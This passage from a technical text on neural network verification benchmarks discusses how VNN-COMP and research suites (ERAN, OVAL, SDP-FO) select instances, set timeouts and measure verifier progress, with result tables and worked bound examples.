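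The table shows the effect of each test for a medium-sized residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, at ε = 1/255. The effects are calculated from accuracies reported in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). The attack was PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. Counts are per 10,000 test images.

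| Images remaining | Total | Known sat | Known unsat | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 5,958 (60%) | 2,908 (29%) | 1,134 (11%) |
| Correctly classified | 5,457 | 1,415 (26%) | 2,908 (53%) | 1,134 (21%) |
| Also withstood PGD | 4,042 | 0 | 2,908 (72%) | 1,134 (28%) |
| Also not proved by CROWN | 1,134 | 0 | 0 | 1,134 (100%) |

The first filter removes misclassified images, all of which give sat instances. Each one is its own counterexample, so a verifier can falsify the property by running the network once. Without this filter, about 45% of a random sample would be trivial instances of this kind.

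The attack filter removes only sat instances, and most of the remaining properties are true. A few sat instances usually remain because PGD can miss counterexamples. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf uses perturbations and thresholds that were adjusted until a simple PGD attack failed, yet α,β-CROWN falsified 6 of its 69 instances in 2026.

The bounding filter removes only the unsat instances that need no branch and bound. After both filters, the hardest ninth of the images remains, and nobody knows in advance how many of them are robust. Using the bounding filter without the attack filter shifts the balance toward sat instances. For this network, 1,415 of the remaining 2,549 images, or 56%, would have known counterexamples.

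### Setting the timeout

VNN-COMP limits a benchmark's total timeout to six hours (21,600 seconds). Benchmark authors can divide this among many instances with short timeouts or a few with long ones.

| Benchmark in 2026 | Instances | Average timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 6.0 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 5.6 h |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 6.0 h |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 6.0 h |
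| VGGNet16 | 18 | 1,200 s | 6.0 h |

The limit is mainly meant to control costs. The 2026 benchmarks together allow each tool 147.5 hours. If all 13 tools had used their full time, the organisers would have paid for about 1,900 machine hours, or nearly $6,000 at the $3 an hour that Müller and colleagues give for 2022. The organisers do not enforce the limit strictly. Ladner and colleagues list totals of 15.0 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf.

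Short timeouts reduce the number of proofs more than the number of counterexamples, because successful attacks are usually quick, while branch and bound may need minutes. They also penalise tools that start slowly. In 2026 the startup overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales. ACT's overhead would use up more than half of a 20-second timeout, so the organisers measure each tool's overhead and adjust its timeouts.

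A timeout that once made a benchmark hard can later be long enough to make it easy. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit.

### The ViT benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team built the ViT benchmark from two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10. It trained both mainly with PGD, the first at a radius of 2/255 and the second at 1/255, and added an IBP loss with a weight of 0.01 for the second. The properties use ε = 1/255 for both networks.

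The team removed every image on which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a method similar to plain CROWN could easily prove robust. It then drew 100 images per network from the rest and gave each image a timeout of 100 seconds.

This attack can take up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 2,000 for the attack used to produce the CIFAR-100 figures above. Any remaining counterexample must be very hard to find, and no tool found one in 2026. The benchmark therefore measures only the ability to prove properties, and a program that answered "unsat" for every instance without reading the network would have received full marks that year.

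The team acknowledges that this version may fail to expose unsound verifiers, and in 2024 it found that a competing verifier, Marabou, was unsound on these transformers. In 2026 ACT reported all 200 instances as unsat, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark has no known counterexamples to check ACT's 77 additional results against.

### The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team controlled the difficulty of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks starting with how it trained the networks. Networks trained only with CROWN-IBP had low accuracy and were easy to verify even with IBP, while verifiers could not prove robustness for networks trained only adversarially. The team therefore combined the CROWN-IBP and adversarial losses, giving CROWN-IBP a weight of 0.95 or 0.99, and trained at a radius of 1/255.

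The original 2022 version applied all three filters and used 10 to 24 images per network. The current version, from 2024, has 100 images for each of two CIFAR-100 networks and 200 for one TinyImageNet network, all at ε = 1/255 with a 100-second timeout. It still excludes every image that plain CROWN could prove robust, but it includes some images with known counterexamples so that the benchmark can expose unsound tools.

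These make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances. Since the bounding filter alone would have left more than half of the instances sat, the team must have deliberately removed most of the sat instances. Ladner and colleagues say only that the TinyImageNet procedure was similar, but the 2026 results suggest that nearly the same share of its instances are sat. The best tools that year falsified 33 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances (16.5%) and 39 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances (19.5%).

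As with per-image radii, the share of solved instances no longer estimates verified accuracy after this kind of filtering, but a reader can partly correct for that. Leaving out the 33 CIFAR-100 instances that it falsified in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 167, or 76%. If that rate applies to the undecided images of the medium-sized network, its verified accuracy is roughly

29.08% + 0.76 × 11.34% = 37.7%.

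The first term is the share that plain CROWN proves, and the second is the estimated contribution of the harder images. Readers can make this correction if an author publishes how many images each filter removed.

The 2022 report lists 10.1 million parameters for the medium CIFAR-100 network and the 2026 report lists 2.5 million, but the network did not shrink. The figures for all three retained networks differ by the same factor of four. A 32-bit weight takes up four bytes, so the older table probably lists file sizes.

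### Challenging Certified Training

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in 2026 by measuring difficulty directly. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which averages a guaranteed loss and an adversarial loss, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. Each of the resulting 60,000 properties had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

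| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) |
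| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) |

In total, 2,994 properties (4.99%) timed out. Even this small share can change which network looks more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's verified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but if every timed-out property were true, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. A verifier would have to resolve more of these properties to show whether widening the network made it more or less robust.

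Kaulen then divided the properties of each network into four groups by running time and sampled from each group.

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts thus make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original properties. Sampling rates also differ widely between networks. Each timed-out instance from the wide network at 2/255 represents about 478 properties, while each one from the wide network at 8/255 represents 44.

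In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, proving 27 of the 60 and falsifying 11, for a total of 38. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of these instances during selection with 1,000 seconds for each, but the six-hour budget allows an average of only 360.

Few authors would have enough computing time to select instances this way, since the timeouts alone used 2,994,000 seconds, almost 35 days on one machine. PGD and CROWN would have sorted the same properties much faster, but they cannot distinguish an instance that takes branch and bound 20 seconds from one that takes an hour.

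### SuperSimple as a test of difficulty

Kaulen also entered SuperSimple in VNN-COMP 2026, partly to identify benchmarks that had become too easy. SuperSimple tries PGD and CROWN, then α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lines to tighten the bound. It never splits a problem. If such a tool solves nearly every instance, the benchmark can no longer measure much progress in branch and bound.

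The table compares it with the best tool on each benchmark. Entries give proofs and then counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 150 | 120 / 29 | 121 / 29 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 53 / 8 | 64 / 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 / 38 | 139 / 47 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 / 11 | 27 / 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 / 33 | 127 / 33 |
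| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 / 35 | 139 / 39 |

By this measure, MalBeWare is almost fully solved, because SuperSimple missed only one of its 150 instances. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found every known counterexample but did not prove any properties.

The CIFAR-100 result shows how much filtering can affect a tool's score. On an unfiltered sample of images that the medium-sized network classifies correctly, PGD and plain CROWN alone would settle 79% of the instances. On the filtered benchmark, SuperSimple solved 16.5%, all by finding counterexamples.

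However, the absence of proofs could have causes other than difficulty. The filter guaranteed that plain CROWN would prove nothing, but α-CROWN gives tighter bounds and could have proved some of the remaining instances. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so it may have run out of time on these large networks. A baseline can show that a benchmark is easy, but when it fails, one has to rule out slow hardware and unsupported operators before concluding that the instances are hard.

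The tools differed much less in how many counterexamples they found than in how many properties they proved. In the competition's regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's 1,182. It proved 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. An author who wants to compare verifiers' proof methods should therefore include enough sat instances to catch unsound tools and use the rest of the time budget for unsat ones.

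### When the filter and a verifier share a method

Like the OVAL radius search, a bounding filter puts tools that use the same bounds at a disadvantage. Suppose two verifiers, A and B, each have a fast first stage that can verify 60 of 100 robust images, and 40 of these images are the same for both. The two first stages are equally good on the full set. If the author removes every image that A's first stage verifies, 40 images remain, of which B's first stage verifies 20 and A's verifies none.

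The two-ReLU example is an extreme case. Its critical radius is 0.15, and interval bounds prove robustness below 0.075. If an author removes the properties that intervals can prove, the remaining true properties have radii from 0.075 up to 0.15. CROWN proves all of these in one pass, so filtering with CROWN instead would leave no true properties.

The α,β-CROWN team used CROWN to filter the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances, then entered a verifier that builds on CROWN. The filter removed the points that would have been easiest for the team to earn. But the team had also trained the networks with CROWN-IBP, which tightens CROWN's bounds and so helps any verifier that refines them. These effects oppose each other, and it is unclear from the 2026 results which is larger. On CIFAR-100, Bright, which uses CROWN-style bounds, proved 89 instances, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, proved 88.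 On TinyImageNet, Bright proved 104 and PyRAT proved 75.

Selecting instances by a complete verifier's running time creates a different bias, as it did for Lu and Kumar's properties. Challenging Certified Training includes 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN failed, which favours competitors that split in a different order. It also includes 24 instances that α,β-CROWN had already solved within 100 seconds, which favours α,β-CROWN because no other tool was guaranteed to solve them in that time.

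An author can reduce these biases by filtering with several unrelated bounding methods and removing only the instances that all of them prove. Keeping a small unfiltered sample alongside the main set also helps, because readers can then see how much of a tool's score depends on the selection.

### Making existing instances harder with ReluSplitter

Filtering can only select from existing instances, but ReluSplitter creates harder ones by adding unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents it as an alternative to generators that retrain or distil a network. Those generators need training data and often produce instances whose correct answer is unknown, whereas an instance rewritten by ReluSplitter has the same answer as the original.

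The number of unstable neurons affects verification difficulty more than network size does. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network where the verifier must split 100 of 1,000 ReLUs will probably be much easier to verify than one where it must split all 200.

Li and Nguyen demonstrate the rewriting on a neuron that computes ReLU(z) with z = x1 + x2 + 1, where x1 ranges from 1 to 4 and x2 from 1 to 2. Since z lies between 3 and 7, the neuron is stable and simply outputs z. ReluSplitter picks an offset inside this range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

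a = ReLU(z − 4.5)

b = ReLU(4.5 − z)

m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

For x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, z is 4. Then a = 0, b = 0.5 and m = 0 − 0.5 + 4.5 = 4, the same output as before. This works for every input because a and b are never both positive.

The input of a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both neurons are unstable. The gap formula for an unstable ReLU, −lu/(u − l), gives 1.5 × 2.5/4 = 0.9375 for each. If a verifier uses lower lines parallel to the upper ones, it can only bound m between z − 0.9375 and z + 0.9375, whereas its bounds on the original neuron's output were exact. Each rewritten neuron loosens the bound on the final margin in this way.

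ReluSplitter can also multiply the inputs of a and b by constants of opposite sign and undo the scaling in m, which distorts some bounds further. Neurons that it does not split pass through the extra layer unchanged. In a convolutional layer, all positions in the image share the same weights, so ReluSplitter has to replace a whole filter and picks the offset that makes the most outputs unstable.

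To measure the effect, Li and Nguyen took instances from four VNN-COMP benchmarks that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They rewrote neurons or filters in the first ReLU layer and tripled the timeout. As a control, they built networks of the same size and structure but without the additional unstable neurons. They ran everything with five random seeds and used the median time. The table gives slowdown as the extra time divided by the original time, so 1 means that verification took twice as long.

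| Benchmark | Verifier | Mean, control | Mean, ReluSplitter | Median, ReluSplitter | Maximum, ReluSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| OVAL21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
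| OVAL21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

The slowdown is uneven. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN took more than 12 times as long on average, but for half of the instances the increase was at most 10%. Many of the original instances were trivial, and most of their running time went to loading libraries and files. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN did not slow down on average, perhaps because splitting the five inputs makes the number of unstable neurons less important.

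At the other extreme, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten OVAL21 and SRI ResNet instances. When Li and Nguyen extended the limit to 20 minutes, only 7 became solvable. The control matters most on SRI ResNet, where α,β-CROWN also timed out on some networks with no additional instability, and the changed structure alone caused about half of its average slowdown.

The VNN-COMP version mixes original and rewritten instances from ACAS Xu, the fully connected MNIST networks, OVAL21 and a CIFAR-10 benchmark of smooth brightness changes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, rewritten instances get three times the timeout of the originals. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

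The benchmark therefore still separates most tools, but no longer the best two. ReluSplitter adds only one kind of difficulty, and a verifier could in principle remove it by recognising that a and b have opposite inputs and merging them back into one neuron. Using harder original instances or rewriting in deeper layers might restore some of the difficulty. Comparing each rewritten instance with its original on the same tool is the most informative test, because the function and property are identical and only the form of the network differs.

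## The ERAN, OVAL and α,β-CROWN research benchmarks

Researchers who propose a new verification method usually test it on networks from earlier papers, because results for competing methods already exist. Three suites are the most widely used. ETH Zurich released the ERAN networks with its verifier of the same name, and the OVAL team at Oxford released three CIFAR-10 networks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) introduced the third suite in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, where they used it to test a verifier called SDP-FO. The α,β-CROWN team has since made this suite a standard test for its own methods.

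The table lists the networks that papers use most. In the last column, "all" means the correct class must score higher than all nine others, and "one" means the property compares it with only one wrong class.

| Suite | Network | Dataset | Neurons | Training | Radius | Images | Wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 5×100 | MNIST | 510 | Standard | 0.026 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | 8×100 | MNIST | 810 | Standard | 0.026 | First 1,000 | All |
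| ERAN | 5×200 | MNIST | 1,010 | Standard | 0.015 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | 8×200 | MNIST | 1,610 | Standard | 0.015 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | ConvSmall | MNIST | 3,604 | Standard | 0.12 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | ConvBig | MNIST | 48,064 | DiffAI | 0.3 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | ConvSmall | CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | PGD | 2/255 | First 1,000 | All |
| ERAN | ConvBig | CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | PGD | 2/255 | First 1,000 | All |
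| ERAN | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | Certified (Wong) | 8/255 | First 1,000 | All |
| oval20 | Base | CIFAR-10 | 3,172 | Wong and Kolter | Per image | 100 | One |
| oval20 | Wide | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | Wong and Kolter | Per image | 100 | One |
| oval20 | Deep | CIFAR-10 | 6,756 | Wong and Kolter | Per image | 100 | One |
| oval21 | Base, Wide, Deep | CIFAR-10 | As above | As above | Per image | 30 in total | All |
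| SDP-FO | CNN-A-Adv | MNIST | 4,804 | PGD | 0.1, later 0.3 | First 200 | All |
| SDP-FO | CNN-A-Adv, CNN-A-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | PGD | 2/255 | First 200 | All |
| SDP-FO | CNN-A-Mix, CNN-A-Mix-4 | CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | Standard and PGD | 2/255 | First 200 | All |
| SDP-FO | CNN-B-Adv, CNN-B-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 16,634 | PGD | 2/255 | First 200 | All |

Only ERAN and SDP-FO use one radius per network, so only their results can be read as verified accuracy.

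Anyone rebuilding one of these networks can check its description by counting neurons. In the Base network, the first convolution turns the 32 × 32 image into 8 channels of 16 × 16 values, the second produces 16 channels of 8 × 8, and a fully connected layer adds 100 neurons. The total is 2,048 + 1,024 + 100 = 3,172 neurons.

The same arithmetic reveals misprints. Wang and colleagues list 412 inputs for Deep's first fully connected layer, but the layer receives eight channels of 8 × 8 values, which makes 512. Dathathri and colleagues give CNN-A's second convolution a stride of 1 (the filter moves one pixel at a time). With that stride, the next layer would have more than 460,000 weights on CIFAR-10, but they report about 200,000 parameters for the whole network. A stride of 2 gives that layer 204,800 weights, which is consistent with the reported total.

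### The ERAN networks

The ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks) repository from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab lists 66 pretrained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but most comparisons use the nine in the table. These nine became standard through three of the lab's own methods, DeepPoly, kPoly and PRIMA. DeepPoly propagates linear bounds and obtains the same bounds as CROWN. kPoly and PRIMA also bound small groups of ReLUs jointly, which captures dependencies lost when a verifier bounds each ReLU separately. *PRIMA* (2021) uses groups of three.

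A researcher who downloads a network by name alone may test the wrong one. Older papers call the two networks with 100 neurons per layer 6×100 and 9×100, but these networks have five and eight hidden layers, so *PRIMA* renamed them 5×100 and 8×100. The repository still uses the old names, and its download list also has a different network called 5x100, which has the same 510 neurons but was trained with DiffAI. For CIFAR-10, the list offers ConvBig only with DiffAI training, while the published results are for a version trained with PGD. Clean accuracy is a quick way to check which network was downloaded. The normally trained 5×100 classifies 960 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and the PGD-trained ConvBig classifies 631 correctly.

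The perturbation radius depends on how the network was trained. The normally trained fully connected MNIST networks are tested at radii of 0.015 and 0.026, or about four and seven brightness levels out of 255. ConvBig, which was trained with DiffAI to be provably robust, is tested at 0.3, or about 76 levels. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 2/255 for the networks trained with PGD and 8/255 for the ResNet with certified training. Other factors also affect the radius, since the normally trained ConvSmall is tested at 0.12 on MNIST.

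These choices of radius largely cancel out the differences in robustness between the networks. On each of the six MNIST networks, between 73% and 91% of the images withstand attack at the chosen radius. If all six networks used the same radius, most instances would be trivial on the normally trained networks, on ConvBig or on both.

The next table shows results that Wang and colleagues compiled in 2021 for the first 1,000 test images. The share of images still classified correctly under PGD attack is an upper bound on verified accuracy, because no verifier can prove robustness where a counterexample exists.

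| Network | CROWN / DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 16.0% | 44.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 18.2% | 36.9% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 29.2% | 57.4% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 25.9% | 50.6% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 34.7% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
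| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 35.9% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 42.1% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.1% | 24.5% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The smallest networks are the hardest to verify. On 8×100, which has 810 neurons, β-CROWN left 20% of the images undecided. It decided every image on the ResNet, which has over 130 times as many neurons, and CROWN alone had left only seven images in 1,000 for better methods to decide. Certified training made the ResNet proofs easy but left the network with a clean accuracy of only 29%. CROWN also proves 71.1% of the images robust on MNIST ConvBig but only 16.0% on 5×100, even though the radius for ConvBig is more than 11 times as large.

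The β-CROWN results for the four fully connected networks rely partly on mixed-integer programming. Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget using it to compute tight bounds for some of the neurons, then ran branch and bound in the remaining time. This works only for very small networks. These four networks leave the most room for improvement in the suite, while a good result on the ResNet is weak evidence of a verifier's quality.

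### The OVAL networks

Base, Wide and Deep are small convolutional networks that the OVAL team trained with Wong and Kolter's method. The oval20 set has 100 single-target properties for each network, in the style of Lu and Kumar. Each property has its own radius and a one-hour time limit.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) collected results from a dozen verifiers on this set. Results from four of these verifiers show how the set went from hard to easy. Each entry gives the average time per property, counting a timeout as 3,600 seconds, followed by the share of timeouts.

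| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| OVAL's entry in VNN-COMP 2020 | 662 s, 16% | 280 s, 6% | 95 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN (2021) | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN (2022) | 4.1 s, 0% | 3.0 s, 0% | 3.9 s, 0% |

Faster hardware and bounds that take less computation explain much of the gain up to 2021. BaBSR solves a linear program for each case and needed over two seconds per case on the Base network. β-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, processed roughly 1,800 cases a second. It examined an average of 208,018 cases per property, compared with 1,021 for BaBSR.

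GCP-CROWN brought the number down to 2,581 with cutting planes. These are extra inequalities that every real solution satisfies but that exclude some impossible combinations allowed by the approximation. The two-ReLU example shows the effect. Let s₁ be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 if it is not, and define s₂ in the same way for the second. At ε = 0.1 neither ReLU can exceed 0.2, so

y1 ≤ 0.2 · s₁ + 0.2 · s₂.

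With s₁ = s₂ = 1 this gives y₁ ≤ 0.4, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.1, the same as with plain intervals. But the two ReLUs are never both positive, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 is a valid cut. Adding it gives y₁ ≤ 0.2 and a margin of at least 0.1, which proves the property without splitting. In GCP-CROWN, a commercial integer-programming solver searches for such cuts on the CPU while bound propagation runs on the GPU.

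One verifier now solves all 300 properties in a few seconds each, so oval20 is no longer useful for ranking the best tools. It is still a convenient regression test, because a new complete verifier that times out on many of these properties has a problem.

For oval21, the team kept the networks but changed almost everything else. The properties cover all nine wrong classes. Two binary searches, rather than BaBSR's running time, determine each radius. There are 30 properties, each with a 12-minute limit.

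These changes made the set much harder. In VNN-COMP 2021, an attack found counterexamples to 3 of the 30 properties, and the best tools proved 11 of the remaining 27. GCP-CROWN later proved 23. The text of *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* gives 22, but the table is consistent with 23, since verification timed out on 4 of the 30 properties and 3 had counterexamples.

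The organisers drew 30 new properties from the same networks in 2022, and later papers mostly use that draw, under the names oval22 or oval21-2022. The upper bound on the number of properties that can be proved is 29, compared with 27 for the 2021 draw. β-CROWN proves 20 and GCP-CROWN 25. *Clip-and-Verify* reached 27 in December 2025. Comparing a result on the 2022 draw with the 2021 result of 11 properties compares tools on different problems. Each property also changes the score by more than three percentage points.

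### The SDP-FO networks and their names

Dathathri and colleagues wanted to verify networks whose training made no concession to the verifier, which they call verification-agnostic. Each name describes the architecture and then the training:

- **CNN-A and CNN-B** are the architectures. Both have two convolutional and two fully connected layers, but CNN-B has about ten times as many parameters.
- **Adv** means adversarial training with PGD.
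- **Mix** means that the loss is the average of the standard loss and the adversarial loss, with equal weights.
- **-4** means a training radius of 4.4/255. CIFAR-10 networks without this suffix have a training radius of 2.2/255, slightly more than the test radius of 2/255, because the small excess improves robustness at 2/255.

CNN-A-Mix-4 is therefore the smaller architecture, trained with both losses at 4.4/255. The name CNN-A-Adv is ambiguous on its own because it is used for both an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network.

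On CIFAR-10, CNN-A has the same layers as OVAL's Wide network but was trained differently. Comparing their results does not isolate the effect of training, because the OVAL radii vary and the oval20 properties test a single class.

Doubling the training radius makes proofs easier without making the network more robust at the test radius. CNN-B-Adv has an accuracy of 80.3% on clean images and 64.0% under PGD attack. CNN-B-Adv-4, trained with twice the radius, has accuracies of 72.0% and 62.0%, but SDP-FO proved 46.0% of the images robust on it, compared with 32.8% on CNN-B-Adv. Dathathri and colleagues found that mixing the standard loss into adversarial training raises clean accuracy considerably but makes the network harder to verify than adversarial training alone does.

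SDP-FO gets its bounds from quadratic constraints. A ReLU with input z and output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) ≤ 0.

The product forces h to equal either 0 or z, so these three conditions describe the ReLU exactly. Solving them exactly is too hard, so the method relaxes them to a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. The relaxation keeps track of products of neuron values, which linear bounds discard. A conventional solver would need about ten petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. SDP-FO does not store the matrices, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

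SDP-FO was a large improvement at the time, proving 32.8% of the images robust on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 2.2% for linear programming. But it took up to three hours per property on a GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated that 200 images with ten labels each would take 5,400 GPU hours, so they quoted the published figures instead of rerunning the method.

### Setting up a run

For α,β-CROWN, a configuration file in the YAML format selects the problem. This part of such a file describes the first 200 CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255:

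```
data:
  dataset: CIFAR
  mean: [0.4914, 0.4824, 0.4467]
  std: [0.2471, 0.2435, 0.2616]
  start: 0
  end: 200
specification:
  norm: .inf
  epsilon: 0.00784313725
```

The image range includes index 0 and excludes index 200. The radius is on the 0–1 scale, and the tool divides it by each colour channel's standard deviation, so converting it beforehand would scale it twice. Another part of the file names the network and its weights.

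ERAN takes the same information as command-line options. The SRI Lab's example for CNN-B-Adv uses `--dataset cifar10`, `--epsilon 0.00784313725` and the same means and standard deviations, given to more digits. If a user leaves out `--mean` and `--std`, ERAN subtracts 0.5 from every CIFAR-10 pixel and divides by 1, which gives this network inputs on the wrong scale.

The two setups use different sets of images. ERAN's example contains the option `--subset b_adv`, which selects 100 particular images instead of the first 200.

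### Progress in verified accuracy

The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks from the original paper to the end of 2025. The SDP-FO row covers 500 test images. All other rows cover the first 200, so each image in them accounts for half a percentage point. The difference in samples matters little here, because the share of images that withstood PGD differs by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two samples.

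| Method | CNN-A-Mix | CNN-B-Adv | CNN-B-Adv-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO (2020) | 39.6% | 32.8% | 46.0% |
| PRIMA (2021) | 37.5% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| β-CROWN (2021) | 41.5% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| GCP-CROWN (2022) | 47.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| BICCOS (January 2025) | 48.5% | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS (December 2025) | 48.0% | 51.5% | 60.5% |
| Withstood PGD | 53.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |

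The best result is within three images of the upper bound on CNN-B-Adv-4 and within nine on CNN-A-Mix. CNN-B-Adv still has 21 undecided images out of 200, so it is the most useful of the three for testing a new method. Some undecided images may be non-robust ones for which PGD failed to find an adversarial example.

BICCOS comes from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025). It gets its cuts from branch and bound itself, without an integer-programming solver. Suppose the verifier has just proved the property for the case in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are active and ReLU 7 is inactive. No counterexample can have that combination, which gives the cut

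s₁ + s₃ − s₇ ≤ 1.

BICCOS then tries to drop conditions that contributed little to the proof. If the bound is still positive without the condition on ReLU 7, the cut becomes s₁ + s₃ ≤ 1 and excludes twice as many combinations. This step is essential because every other branch of the same search already differs from the proved case in at least one split, so the original cut would exclude nothing new there. BICCOS also searches several trees briefly at the start, since a cut found in one is valid in all of them. Because BICCOS does not depend on a solver, it also helps on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, where GCP-CROWN's solver was too slow to help.

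*Clip-and-Verify* uses the split conditions to shrink the input region. Suppose the region is the square from 0.4 to 0.6 in both coordinates and a split implies x1 + x2 ≤ 0.9. Since x2 is at least 0.4, x1 can be at most 0.5, and the same holds for x2. The verifier can discard three quarters of the square and tighten the bounds inside the network. On one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, updating those bounds for the smaller region took 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recalculation took 10 seconds.

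Of the last two methods in the table, BICCOS with clipping scores lower than BICCOS alone because the two papers got different results for BICCOS itself. *Clip-and-Verify* reran BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv and got 51.0% instead of the published 54.5%, with the same limit of 200 seconds. That rerun proved seven fewer images than the published run, and adding clipping gained one back. Different hardware or settings probably caused the drop. BICCOS's published results for this network range from 52.0% to 54.5%, depending on which of its components are switched on. Clipping helped more on the 2022 draw of oval21, where it raised the number of proofs from 25 to 27. It also often saved time. On CNN-B-Adv, the average time for a proved image fell from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds.

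Differences of one or two images between papers should therefore carry little weight. A rerun of the older method on the same machine is better evidence than its published figure, provided the rerun comes close to that figure.

### When the same network gives incomparable numbers

PRIMA has two published results on CNN-B-Adv at 2/255: 43% and 38.0%. The higher one comes from *PRIMA* itself and covers 100 random images, all of which the network classifies correctly. The lower one, from Wang and colleagues, covers the first 200 test images, including those that the network misclassifies. A misclassified image can never count as verified, so the second percentage has a lower ceiling. Multiplying by the clean accuracy makes the first result roughly comparable:

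0.43 × 80.3% = 34.5%.

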